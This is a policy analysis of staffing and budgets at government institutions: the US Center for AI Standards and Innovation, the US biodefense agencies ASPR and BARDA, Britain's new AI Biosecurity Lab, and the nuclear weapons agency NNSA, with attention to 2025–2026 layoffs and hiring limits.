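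It is also uncertain whether the center would get more money, because Congress sets the budget. Kratsios told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, so he may be a useful ally. But the center has an estimated 20 to 30 full-time staff, and it would lose at least a tenth of them if the three officials stopped working for it. The loss would be smaller if they kept managing their teams from the White House.

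### Why a new agency is exposed

Most staff at a young agency are still in their first year, on probation, and have weak protection against dismissal. Anyone who joined the institute from outside government after 3 March 2024 was still on probation when NIST carried out its dismissals. The institute's researchers kept their jobs because officials chose to spare technical staff.

This danger has since eased for those who stayed, but it would return if the center grew. If the center doubled its staff in a year, about half of them would again be on probation.

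The center also has no law establishing it. Biden's administration created it by executive action, and Trump's has twice renamed it without asking Congress. A future commerce secretary could merge it into another office or close it in much the same way.

The center's budget is also small. Congress provided up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. The center also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology, which it is spreading over two years, bringing its 2026 total to about $15 million. Published comparisons with Britain differ because some include the loan and others don't. The budget of Britain's AISI is nearly nine times the annual appropriation but just under six times the total with the loan, the ratio Transformer gives.

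Staff costs take up a much larger share of this budget than of AISI's. Thirty people on the highest ordinary federal salary would cost about $5.9 million a year before benefits, well over half of the regular $10 million. The rest would have to cover computing, offices and outside expertise. Raising salaries would therefore help the center little without a larger budget.

### Ways into the center

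In December 2025 CAISI invited people to register their interest through a short online form. It wanted software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, structural biologists and measurement specialists. Like AISI, it described itself as a startup within government. It has offices in Washington and San Francisco, so researchers at San Francisco's AI companies could join without moving across the country.

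Those who want a permanent career need a federal job. The Office of Personnel Management has authorized agencies to hire directly for technical AI posts through 2028. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the Trump-allied think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that attracting candidates is therefore now harder than choosing them. The administration has also kept federal hiring frozen since January 2025. That year, new staff made up at most 2 percent of the workforce at each science agency Zhang examined. The center's appeal for recruits suggests that it expected at least some posts to be exempt from the freeze.

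Besides federal staff and guest researchers, the center can draw on experts at nonprofits through agreements with those organizations. NIST has announced a joint research and development agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Such agreements take few experts away from the rest of the field, because the nonprofits keep their staff. But the government still needs its own staff to decide what to test and to explain the results to officials.

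### The federal pay ceiling

The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal staff, allowed salaries of up to $195,200 in 2025. Agencies can add bonuses of up to 25 percent of salary, or 50 percent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management, along with smaller awards. Salary, bonuses and awards together cannot normally exceed $250,600. An employee on the top salary reaches $244,000 with a 25 percent bonus, so the higher bonus rate could normally add only $6,600 more. The Office could lift the limit for certain AI jobs by granting them "critical position pay".

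According to the America First Policy Institute, the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000, about twice the maximum federal salary. Recruits from industry may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

The top technical package at Britain's AISI, £145,000, is worth about $193,000, almost the same as the highest General Schedule salary. With bonuses, the American center could pay more. Low pay makes recruitment difficult in both countries, but it cannot explain why the British institute has grown so much larger. The institute's bigger budget and steadier political support better explain the difference.

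### Proposals to make the center permanent

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored the main bill to give the center a basis in law, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. It would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to provide the money in separate spending bills, because an authorization only permits spending.

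Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He had earlier said that the center probably needs close to $100 million a year, and at the committee meeting he proposed an amendment to authorize that sum. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he withdrew it, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he favored a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. A House rule on spending limits was also an obstacle, according to Transformer.

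A budget of $100 million would be slightly larger than AISI's current one. The America First Policy Institute wants between $50 million and $100 million, and OpenAI has also called for more money and support. Few people seem to defend the present budget publicly, but it has not changed.

Obernolte has also drafted a much broader bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million for the center, move it from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department, and have it license the private auditors that AI companies would have to use. The draft would also override many state laws on AI, a provision most Democrats found too sweeping. Transformer judged in July that the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress.

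Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, have revived a bill on AI standards. It would set up a prize competition and a program of testbeds, where researchers can try out AI systems.

Some proposals would change who employs the center's staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* recommends a federally funded research center that an outside organization would run for the Commerce Department. Its researchers would not be federal employees, so the General Schedule would not limit their pay. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the center to the Energy, State or Defense Department instead, because the Commerce Department's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety testing.

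Transformer argues that a law would protect the center from political influence and help it attract talent. The law would make the center harder to close, so a candidate could be more confident that the job would exist in three years. But it would not have kept Burns in his post unless it had also limited who could dismiss the director, and it would not protect new recruits during their probation.

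The center still uses the name CAISSI rather than the one in Obernolte's bill, and in November its regular budget was still $10 million. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

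## The US biodefense agencies and a new British laboratory

US biodefense is much older and larger than the American AI center. It also has no single employer, whereas the AI center is run from one office. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the health department, leads the federal medical response to emergencies and keeps the national stockpile of drugs, vaccines and supplies. Its research arm is the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026) describes how BARDA pays companies to take new medicines through late-stage development and then buys them for the stockpile, often because they have no other buyer.

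The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), also in the health department, tracks outbreaks and helps states prepare for them. The Department of Homeland Security decides which chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents threaten the country, and BARDA plans its spending around the resulting list of 17. The Defense Department develops vaccines, detectors and protective clothing for its own forces. It also fills civilian shortages, as it did with medical care during the 2017 hurricanes. In 2022 Congress created a White House pandemic office to coordinate all these bodies.

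Most American public health workers work outside the federal biodefense agencies. State and local health departments had about 239,000 staff in 2022, according to a study cited in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2025). The federal agencies employ far fewer people, but they hold the stockpile, see the classified intelligence and write the contracts with drug companies, so a biologist who wants to decide which smallpox drug the country buys has to work for the government.

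### How ASPR nearly doubled in three years

ASPR's workforce grew from 1,055 people in September 2019 to 1,856 in September 2022, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2024). Contractors made up 479 of the 801 additional people, about 60 percent. Officials told GAO that they had used contractors to expand quickly and paid for them with emergency COVID-19 money. They expected to use fewer as that money ran out.

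Two offices created during the pandemic depended most on contractors. By the end of fiscal 2022, contractors made up 89 percent of the staff in the office in charge of COVID-19 vaccines and 75 percent in the one that strengthens medical supply chains.

ASPR's permanent federal staff also grew, from 656 to 882. The number of biologists tripled, from 30 to 92, and acquisitions staff rose from 40 to 90. These two groups accounted for half of the growth. Still, only about one in ten permanent employees was a biologist. Most of the others managed programs, planned for disasters, or bought and moved supplies.

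### GAO's criticisms and what became of them

GAO's broadest criticism was that ASPR did not know which skills it needed. Managers in each program office asked for the people they wanted, and finance staff checked that the office could afford them. Nobody compared these requests across the agency, even when ASPR reorganized in February 2023. ASPR had studied only a few areas in detail. It was growing mainly through contracts, but one of these studies, completed in April 2022, found that it was short of 165 contract specialists and 431 people authorized to monitor contracts.

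GAO recommended that ASPR identify the areas most in need of study and then assess its whole workforce. In March 2024, ASPR hired a company to do the full assessment, which was finished a year later. That same month, the health department announced that it would move ASPR into CDC, so the assessment covered an agency that was about to lose its independence. GAO has closed both recommendations as implemented.

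A second criticism was that ASPR's plan to do its own hiring had only one target, to save about $7 million a year. ASPR also wanted its own office to be faster, more accurate and better at finding scientists and emergency responders than the agencies that had always hired on its behalf. The health department's central hiring unit, which handled about half the work, had at one point taken 170 days to fill a post.

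By August 2023 the central unit had cut its hiring time to 106 days, so without a target for speed, ASPR could have spent two years building a hiring office that was no faster. GAO also pointed out that the federal disaster agency and the Food and Drug Administration do their own hiring and still struggle to fill posts. ASPR finalized time limits and quality measures for the new office in October 2024, and GAO closed this recommendation too.

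GAO was still concerned about who would do the hiring. The new office needed 41 more personnel specialists, and agencies across the government were short of them. A contractor had earlier put the number at 61. GAO asked for a recruitment plan that took the shortage into account. ASPR responded by advertising more widely, attending recruitment events and offering remote work, and it also lowered its target to 38.

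By April 2025 ASPR had hired 23 of the 38. Ten more people had accepted offers, but President Trump's hiring freeze of 20 January canceled those offers. GAO closed the recommendation and credited ASPR with meeting 86 percent of its goal, a figure that seems to include the ten people who never started. Without them, it is about 60 percent. ASPR's recruitment methods were working when the freeze began, so it had done what GAO asked, but it still had fewer specialists than it had planned for.

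### Doctors and nurses on call

ASPR's National Disaster Medical System also enrolls doctors, nurses and paramedics who keep their ordinary jobs and become federal employees when ASPR calls them up. In 2018 the health department set a target of 6,290 responders. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) found that officials had chosen this number without working out which skills they needed. They also had not accounted for a nationwide emergency or several emergencies at once.

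ASPR has never come close to that target. It had 3,667 responders in December 2019 and 4,239 in February 2023. In September 2023 it lowered the target to 4,575, partly because it had found responders hard to hire for a decade. By March 2026 the number of responders had fallen to 3,569, lower than before the pandemic and about 1,000 short of the new target. ASPR officials told GAO in May that they had stopped hiring so they could spend their limited money on training the responders they had. GAO has closed four of its five recommendations from 2020. The remaining one is for ASPR to fill the gap.

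ASPR based the lower target on two hurricanes in a row. Responders help most in local disasters like these, because a nurse from Ohio can work in Florida for two weeks without much harm to patients in Ohio. In a pandemic, both states need her, and calling her up mostly moves the shortage from one hospital to another. Even a full roster would therefore be of limited use against a disease that had spread across the country.

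For fiscal 2027 the president asked Congress to cut the system's budget from $77 million to $65 million. He also proposed closing the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of more than 260,000 local volunteers. ASPR justified the closure by saying that the corps duplicates some of the system's work. But the system is a thousand people short and has stopped hiring, so it seems unlikely to be able to take over the corps's work.

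### The same problems in the states

GAO found similar difficulties in state and local health departments when it reviewed 69 studies and interviewed officials in 11 places for its 2025 report. Much of the departments' funding is temporary or restricted to particular activities, so they struggle to offer permanent jobs. Other employers pay more, civil service rules slow hiring, and the work is stressful. City and county departments lost 17 percent of their staff between 2008 and 2019, and many then hired temporary staff to deal with COVID-19.

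Some of these gaps can be closed. Maine raised the pay of its public health nurses and sped up hiring, then fully met its need for nurses. These measures are ordinary, but they require a budget that a department can count on from year to year.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The health department employed 92,620 people in fiscal 2024 and 75,134 in December 2025, according to federal personnel data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*. CDC's staff fell 24 percent, from 12,820 to 9,769, and ASPR's fell 9 percent.

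In February 2025 CDC began dismissing probationary employees, NPR's *Layoffs start at CDC, targeting probationary staff* reported. In March Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced a restructuring that would cut 20,000 full-time posts and, by his department's estimate, save $1.8 billion a year. About 10,000 people received layoff notices on 1 April. Many learned they had lost their jobs when their badges stopped working, according to Consultant360's *CDC staff overhauls create confusion, impact public health programs*.

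Another round followed in October, during a government shutdown. CDC staff received about 1,250 notices, but the department withdrew more than half within days, saying it had sent them in error. Axios' *CDC purge hits 600 workers in key offices despite reversals* (2025) listed the official running the measles response among the recipients. Since her notice was a mistake, the department probably had not checked very carefully which posts it needed. FedScoop reported that the cuts also reached CDC's human resources team, so the agency stood to lose some of the people it would need to rebuild.

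The October layoff notices at ASPR went to people who would be hard to replace. Powers Health's *700 CDC layoffs reversed amid backlash over cuts to disease response teams* (2025) cited a Washington Post report that the recipients included staff with top-secret clearance who worked with intelligence agencies on pandemics and weaponized pathogens, as well as people who organized biodefense drills or monitored outbreak data. The department said each division had designated these employees non-essential, and would not discuss individual offices.

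The law that ended the government shutdown in November 2025 canceled the layoffs that agencies had begun during it and barred new ones until the end of January 2026. In May 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services resumed layoffs. An official told Bloomberg Law that the department was completing layoffs it had already announced, but did not give numbers (*Health Department Workers Face Fresh Layoffs, Reclassifications*, 2026). A month earlier the department was planning 12,000 new hires in line with the administration's priorities, according to Pink Sheet's *After Layoffs, HHS Plans 12,000 New Hires Aligned With Trump Administration Priorities*.

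Officials defended the cuts by saying the department had become bloated under Biden, when its workforce grew by 17 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS reverses hundreds of CDC layoffs*. This is partly fair, since some of the growth was for a pandemic that had ended. But if the 17 percent figure is right, the department had about 79,000 employees before that growth, and about 4,000 fewer than that by December 2025.

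CDC's total covers everything from smoking to food poisoning, so it does not show how many of the 3,051 people it lost worked on preparedness. The White House also lost expertise. Paul Friedrichs, the first director of its pandemic office, left when Biden's term ended, and Gerald Parker, who led biosecurity work there under Trump, resigned in July 2025.

### What happened to ASPR and BARDA

Kennedy's plan would have made ASPR part of CDC. In NOTUS's *A Little-Known Agency With a Big Role in Disaster Response*, former officials said this could prevent ASPR from preparing the government for emergencies. One point in favor of a merger was that CDC and ASPR run separate preparedness programs, one for health departments and one for hospitals, and GAO called in March 2026 for better coordination between them, as Brady (2026) reported in *GAO urges improved coordination in HHS emergency preparedness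 programs*. The administration's 2027 budget, however, makes ASPR a separate division again, according to HFMA's *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2027 Budget* (2026).

Published counts of ASPR's staff range from about 900 to more than 5,000, depending on who is in them.

| Date | Figure | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1,055 | Federal staff, uniformed health officers and contractor staff |
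| September 2022 | 1,856 | The same groups |
| Fiscal 2024 | 5,123 | Personnel records, apparently including responders on call |
| December 2025 | 4,679 | The same |
| January 2026 | About 915 | Federal staff and uniformed officers, in a shutdown plan |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 950 | Full-time equivalent federal posts, including uniformed officers |

The shutdown plan is the most useful of these for judging the cuts. HHS, the health department, wrote in January 2026 that ASPR would keep 663 people, or 72 percent of its staff, if its funding lapsed. These figures and the plan's other percentages imply a total staff of about 915. That total includes 75 uniformed officers, which leaves about 840 civilians, compared with 882 permanent federal staff in 2022 and 656 in 2019.

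These categories don't match exactly, and the count predates the layoffs of May 2026. Still, ASPR seems to have kept most of its growth in permanent staff through the first year of cuts. The 9 percent fall in the personnel records may partly reflect the loss of responders, who outnumber the agency's regular staff by almost four to one.

ASPR's budget lists 268 posts at BARDA in both fiscal 2025 and 2026, and another 181 for the stockpile. For 2027 it moves most salaries into a single line covering 734 posts, which ASPR's leaders can divide as they choose, so BARDA would no longer have a fixed number. The office for COVID-19 vaccines had 34 posts in 2025 and none in 2026. ASPR seems to have moved these posts to emergency operations, where staff rose by exactly 34 in the same year.

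The 2027 budget request would reduce BARDA's funding more than its staff. It would cut the research and development budget by 31 percent, to $654 million. BARDA's research and purchases currently come to nearly $7 million a year per post, so a cut of this size would leave experienced staff with far fewer projects to run. Congress may not agree to the cut. For 2026, it gave ASPR $867 million more than the president had requested.

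CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that ASPR's three-year budget, based on the agency's own professional judgment, asks for $33.2 billion for BARDA. That is about $11 billion a year, several times what the president requested. BARDA could hardly spend that much with 268 people, so it would have to hire many more or turn to contractors again.

### Surge staffing and lasting capacity

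The case for temporary staff in an emergency is strong. In early 2020 an agency that waited 170 days to fill each post would have missed the first wave of COVID-19. A contractor can supply its existing staff, and the agency can let them go when the emergency ends. Permanent posts would have committed ASPR to salaries that Congress had funded only for the crisis, and left it with hundreds of people hired to distribute one vaccine.

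Temporary hiring may also draw fewer experts away from the rest of the field. An engineer from a logistics company can spend 18 months organizing vaccine deliveries and then return to the company. But if several agencies hire through contractors at once, as they did during the pandemic, some of them will be bidding for the same specialists.

When temporary workers' contracts end, however, the government loses people who know which factories can make a vaccine and which suppliers failed to deliver. Unless permanent staff have learned this from them, the next emergency team has to find it out again. Contractors also need supervision. ASPR's shortage of 431 people to monitor contracts was partly a limit on how many contractors it could absorb, since adding more would have given each supervisor more work to check.

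ASPR's 62 additional biologists are the clearest example of growth that could last. They hold permanent posts and can judge a drug company's data between outbreaks as well as during them. Multi-year funding helps keep such staff. In a shutdown, BARDA can pay many of its staff for up to five months from a two-year appropriation, while ASPR employees on annual funding may have to stop work.

A sensible agency would combine the two, keeping enough permanent experts to plan for emergencies and direct a much larger temporary force. On-call responders are a third option, cheaper than permanent staff and faster to deploy than new hires. But they too need regular training and funding in years without an emergency, and ASPR has found both hard to obtain.

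### Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab

While American agencies were losing staff, the British government announced £100 million on 24 October 2026 for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes an independent nonprofit that will recruit from industry and universities, as AISI does, and have enough autonomy to work as quickly as a company.

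OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to another £200 million in computing, model access, usage credits and technical support, but no cash. Salaries will therefore have to come from the £100 million and whatever the lab can raise from donors. Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, pointed out that the announcement did not name a director or give a location, start date or funding period.

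As a rough estimate, the lab could employ about 65 people if the £100 million had to last five years, half of it went on staff, and each person cost £150,000 a year including pension. That would be well over half the size of AISI's technical staff, but a small fraction of ASPR's.

In an earlier job advert, *Deputy Director, AI Biosecurity Lab* (June 2026), DSIT sought someone to lead the team that would set up the lab. Within twelve months, this person was to recruit a chair, a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a chief scientific officer and the first scientists and engineers. DSIT wanted someone who would rather leave a post empty than make a mediocre hire, so the lab may well grow slowly at first.

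The person hired to build the lab would earn between £81,000 and £117,800, less than the £125,000 AISI offered in September for a lead engineer on its own chemical and biological team (AI Security Institute, *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio*). The lab will probably have to pay its scientists more than civil service scales allow, which it can presumably do as an independent nonprofit.

The deputy director was to report to AISI's chief technology officer and its director. Both were replaced within a few months of the advert, so whoever took the post has had to build a new institution under changing leadership.

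The lab is likely to compete with AISI for some staff. AISI's chemical and biological team already employs virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts alongside machine learning researchers. The team studies whether AI could help someone cause harm, while the lab will build defenses, but both need the few people who understand pathogens and can also work with advanced models. HM Treasury announced another £65 million at the same time for monitoring diseases and developing countermeasures, which will increase demand for biologists elsewhere in the British government.

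Security rules narrow the choice further. For the deputy director's job, DSIT strongly preferred candidates who held or could obtain Developed Vetting, a high level of British security clearance that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. If the lab applies similar rules to its classified work, an American who lost a biodefense job at ASPR would have the right experience but could not easily do the equivalent job in London, though she might still qualify for unclassified research.

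The lab could also recruit newcomers to biodefense, such as scientists who design cancer drugs with AI and could learn to design antivirals. But its founding scientists will probably come from within biodefense, because the lab needs people who already know the threats and can teach the newcomers.

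## The National Nuclear Security Administration and the weapons laboratories

Unlike ASPR, which turned to contractors to get through an emergency, NNSA depends on them all the time. The government owns the eight sites of the American nuclear weapons complex and hires companies and universities to run them. The Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories design weapons. Another four sites produce and assemble the parts, and scientists carry out experiments at the eighth, in Nevada. In September 2026 GAO reported that NNSA spends over $20 billion a year on nine such contracts, roughly four-fifths of its budget.

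In 2024 each federal official oversaw roughly thirty contractor employees. The federal staff has since shrunk, and the ratio has risen to about 34 or 40 to one, depending on which GAO count of contractor employees is used. GAO counted 59,000 at the eight sites in July 2026, but by October it put the number at about 70,000. The larger figure may include people outside those sites, such as staff at the Navy's reactor laboratories.

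### What the contractor model allows and requires

Laboratory scientists are not civil servants, so the federal pay scale and hiring rules do not apply to them. A laboratory can make a physicist an offer without a civil service competition, and can pay her more than the federal official who oversees her work. The Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a national AI laboratory relies on the same arrangement.

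This freedom is limited because NNSA must approve changes to its contractors' pay and benefits, a process GAO has urged it to streamline, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Plans To Tweak HR Processes After GAO Recommendations About Recruiting, Retention*. Contractor jobs are also not fully secure. Sandia shed about 400 people in fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Senate NDAA provision could protect NNSA staff from DOGE axe*.

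The model also gives a lot of responsibility to a small number of officials, who set the direction of each program, write budgets, manage contracts and check security at the sites. NNSA's budget of $25 billion works out to about $14 million a year per official, twice BARDA's figure. Officials who cannot follow the engineering have to trust what the contractor tells them.

GAO's May 2024 report gives two examples of what can go wrong. An independent analysis of one major project found that NNSA staff had noticed cost and schedule problems too late, and NNSA eventually terminated the project, partly for this reason. An April 2020 internal review of two warhead modernization programs found that program offices did not have enough people to evaluate the contractors' technical decisions. The shortage left some risks only partly addressed and contributed to the failure of a key electrical component.

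NNSA has also considered supervising its contractors less. In 2022 an internal report recommended giving them more authority over operations, which could reduce the number of officials the agency needs. That might work for routine decisions, where a second approval adds little. The failed component is a reason not to do the same for technical decisions, since the review attributed the failure to too little federal scrutiny.

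### How many officials NNSA said it needed

A 2018 study by NNSA and the Office of Personnel Management found that NNSA needed 1,928 full-time posts for its workload at the time, 320 more than it had. In 2020, NNSA's cost-estimating office estimated that the agency would need 2,369 posts in fiscal 2026, 684 more than it had in 2020. GAO judged the methods of both studies sound.

NNSA did not ask for that many people. Its budget requests reached the level in the 2018 study, but in 2024 it was planning to request only 2,166 posts for fiscal 2026, about 200 below the level in the 2020 study. Officials gave GAO several reasons:

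- From 2014 to 2022 a law capped the number of federal posts, at 1,690 for much of that time and at 1,890 from 2020.
- The Energy Department and the White House budget office limited how much NNSA could request.
- Congress usually provided slightly less than the president requested for salaries.
- NNSA did not think it could recruit and train so many people in one year, so it planned to grow by 4 or 5 percent a year.
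- It had not built detailed workforce planning into its budgets, so it could not make a strong case for more posts.

The staffing cap explains less than it seems to, because NNSA could exceed it by sending Congress a justification, and in some years did not even request the full number. For fiscal 2020 it requested 1,753 posts when the law allowed 1,890. Limits on training are a more serious obstacle. The experienced officials who would train newcomers also oversee the contractors, so NNSA could absorb only a limited number of recruits even if Congress provided all the money.

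In the Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses FY 2026 Congressional Request* (2025), NNSA asked for 2,003 posts, 163 fewer than in its 2024 plan and 366 fewer than in the 2020 study.

| Federal staff at NNSA | Number |
|---|---|
| Need in 2018, according to the 2018 study | 1,928 |
| Need by fiscal 2026, according to the 2020 study | 2,369 |
| Planned request for fiscal 2026, as of 2024 | 2,166 |
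| Actual request for fiscal 2026 | 2,003 |
| Peak headcount, early fiscal 2025 | 1,991 |
| Headcount, March 2026 | 1,755 |
| Request for fiscal 2027 | 1,992 |

The headcounts and the full-time posts are slightly different measures, but they are close enough to compare. The 2020 study probably understates the present need, because it did not account for the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, whose contract NNSA was due to take over from the cleanup office in 2025.

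### Recruiting against its own contractors

NNSA hired 1,736 people for these posts in the ten years to 2022 and lost about 1,700, so nearly all its hiring replaced people who had left. About half of those who left retired, and almost all the rest resigned or moved to other agencies. Resignations and transfers had been rising since 2018, and the attrition rate was generally higher than in the rest of the Energy Department or the government as a whole.

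The agency has more freedom over hiring than most federal agencies. Congress lets it fill up to 1,200 technical and contracting posts without the usual competition, at a basic salary of up to $191,900 in 2024, before any supplement for local living costs. It made 44 percent of its hires under this authority. Even so, officials in more than half of its 23 offices told GAO they had difficulty matching other employers' pay and benefits.

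Some of those employers are NNSA's own contractors. An engineer who leaves a weapons laboratory for the federal office that oversees it fills one vacancy and creates another, so the field gains only if she contributes more as an overseer. When an official leaves the agency for a laboratory, the agency loses her skills, but the country still benefits from them.

Recruitment is especially hard at Los Alamos because the area is remote and expensive and many of the jobs cannot be done from home. The federal office there received 22 percent of NNSA's incentive payments from 2013 to 2022. Across NNSA, these payments totaled only about $3.6 million over the ten years, or roughly $200 a year per employee, so it is not surprising that they didn't solve the problem.

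NNSA also knew little about which of its recruiting and retention efforts worked. Some of the former employees it surveyed said they had left because of heavy workloads and a lack of colleagues. The survey results did not always reach managers who could have acted on them, and one official told GAO that his office had to guess why its staff had left. The agency counted the résumés it collected at recruiting events but did not check which events produced the most candidates.

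### The firings of February 2025

On 13 February 2025 the Energy Department fired about 300 people at NNSA, roughly 15 percent of its federal staff. Flatoff reported in *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired* (2025) that the administration decided to rehire almost all of them after criticism from experts, members of Congress and the public.

Energy Secretary Chris Wright explained the firings to a Senate committee in 2026, in an exchange published by the Office of Senator Mark Kelly. He said that in his first week in the job he had assumed employees on probation were new recruits still in training, when a person with 15 years at the department could be on probation after moving to a new role. Wright called the decision a "screw up" and took the blame. He testified that he realized the mistake within 24 hours, that the department then called everyone back, and that all but two returned.

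Kelly was more concerned about how the department had carried out the firings. He said some people in critical jobs immediately lost their access to classified information and could not hand over their work, while others in less urgent posts kept their access long after their dismissal.

NNSA therefore lost very few people directly to the firings. It may have lost more through resignations, because staff had seen how easily they could be fired. Rob Plonski, an NNSA manager, wrote publicly two days later that the agency was losing years of knowledge with no clear plan to replace it.

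### Resignations, a hiring freeze and a furlough

Most of the staff losses came afterward and attracted less attention. According to GAO's October 2026 report, NNSA's federal staff fell from its peak of 1,991 early in fiscal 2025 to 1,755 in the second quarter of fiscal 2026, a loss of 11.9 percent. That is about 170 fewer people than the agency needed in 2018, when it had less work. Measured against the 2020 study, about 26 percent of the posts NNSA needs are empty.

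GAO attributed the fall to very limited hiring and departures, mostly voluntary retirements and resignations. Bureaucracy Times' *The National Security Exemption Was Good for Thirty-Five Hires* (2026), a blog post about the GAO report, gives 35 hires and 256 departures. This is a net loss of 221 rather than 236, probably because the counts cover slightly different dates.

Over the previous decade, NNSA hired an average of about 174 people a year and lost about 170. If the 35 hires and 256 departures cover roughly a year, the agency hired about 139 fewer people than usual and lost about 86 more. The hiring freeze would then account for about 60 percent of the resulting staff shortfall, and the extra departures for the rest. NNSA was supposed to have some protection from the freeze. A spokesperson told USA Today that the agency could still fill some critical posts and called the staff reductions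 "manageable" (*Understaffed nuke agency hit by DOGE and safety worries*).

Bureaucracy Times reports that NNSA's critical occupations, which include nuclear engineers and contract specialists, shrank by 13.6 percent, slightly more than the workforce as a whole. One field office lost 40 percent of the staff who oversaw nuclear security. This may have been only a handful of people, but a small office has few others to take over their work. *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the staff reductions led NNSA to cut back its oversight of how sites protect nuclear material.

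In 2023, NNSA began working out how many people each office needed, so that it could make a better case for them in its fiscal 2026 budget. GAO found that NNSA halted this work in response to presidential directives in early 2025. The study might have helped the agency argue for replacing the staff it lost.

In October 2025, during the government shutdown, NNSA furloughed about 1,400 federal employees and kept fewer than 400 at work. The furloughed employees returned when Congress restored funding the following month, so the furlough did not itself reduce the headcount. But it gave employees with offers from private companies another reason to accept them.

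The cuts could not have saved much money. At an April 2025 hearing, Senator Angus King calculated that cutting 20 percent of the staff would save two-tenths of a percent of NNSA's budget, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). The salaries account is only 2 percent of the fiscal 2026 budget, so a rough check gives about 0.4 percent. NNSA is supervising 28 large construction projects, and GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) estimates that together they will cost more than $30 billion. An official who prevented a 1 percent overrun on them would save $300 million, more than half of what the agency spends each year on federal salaries and expenses.

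### The plan to rebuild

Brandon Williams, who became NNSA's administrator in September 2025, told senators on 29 April 2026 that he wanted to hire about 100 federal employees. He described them as targeted hires and stressed their quality. The exchange appears in *Senator Murray Presses Administration Officials on Trump Pitch to Bloat War Budget*, from the Office of Senator Patty Murray.

Hiring 100 people would not rebuild NNSA and might not even keep it at its present size. If staff left at the old average rate of 170 a year, the agency would still shrink by 70. In written evidence to a House committee a week earlier, *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*, Williams (2026) said NNSA expected to have 1,992 full-time staff if Congress met its budget request for fiscal 2027. To grow from 1,755 to that number within a year, it would need to hire about 400 people, including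 replacements for those who leave. Either the target of 100 covered only the remaining months of fiscal 2026, or the two figures are inconsistent.

Congress may not fund the increase. In May, a House committee approved $525 million for NNSA's salaries and expenses, the same as in 2026 and $52 million less than the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

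NNSA lost 12 percent of its staff in about a year and a half. If it had the money to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, the pace it considered reasonable in 2024, it would still need about three years to return to its 2025 peak and six to eight to reach the 2,369 posts in the 2020 study.

The share of NNSA staff who are eligible to retire has fallen. The agency's previous administrator had expected it to rise from 19 percent in 2023 to 34 percent by 2028, but Williams put it at 16.6 percent for the end of fiscal 2026. The share most likely fell because many of the older staff have already retired. The agency now faces fewer retirements in the next few years, but it has also lost people who remember how earlier projects went wrong.

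### A worse case at the cleanup office

The Energy Department's Office of Environmental Management lost a much larger share of its staff than NNSA did. The office cleans up the buildings, soil and groundwater contaminated by decades of weapons production. It does not maintain warheads or prevent proliferation, so its losses have little direct effect on the risk of nuclear war. But its officials, like NNSA's, oversee hazardous projects at nuclear sites, and GAO has measured what happened at the office in more detail.

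GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026) found that the office's staff fell from 1,272 in fiscal 2023 to 856 at the end of fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2025 alone, 409 people left, 312 of them through the deferred resignation program. Of the 409, 180 had mission-critical jobs. The office lost 14 nuclear engineers and had 19 left. In 2023, the office had said it needed 1,515 positions. GAO calculated a vacancy rate of 45 percent against that number, up from 17 percent in its 2024 report.

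Employees with the best prospects elsewhere, or closest to retirement, have the most reason to accept a voluntary departure program, and they are often the people an agency most needs to keep. Wright testified that the department refused some staff the offer and persuaded them to stay. This may help explain why NNSA lost 12 percent of its staff while the cleanup office lost about a third.

The office plans to hire about 174 people in fiscal 2026, but the new hires cannot immediately replace those who left. At Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington state, federal staff fell from 305 to 209 in one year, The Spokesman-Review reported. GAO found that recruits there struggle to make up for the knowledge lost when experienced staff leave, according to Exchange Monitor's *Weapons Complex Monitor Vol. 37 No. 20*. Federal project directors also need long training before they qualify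 to oversee certain large projects, so the office pays for a filled post before the person in it can do the whole job.

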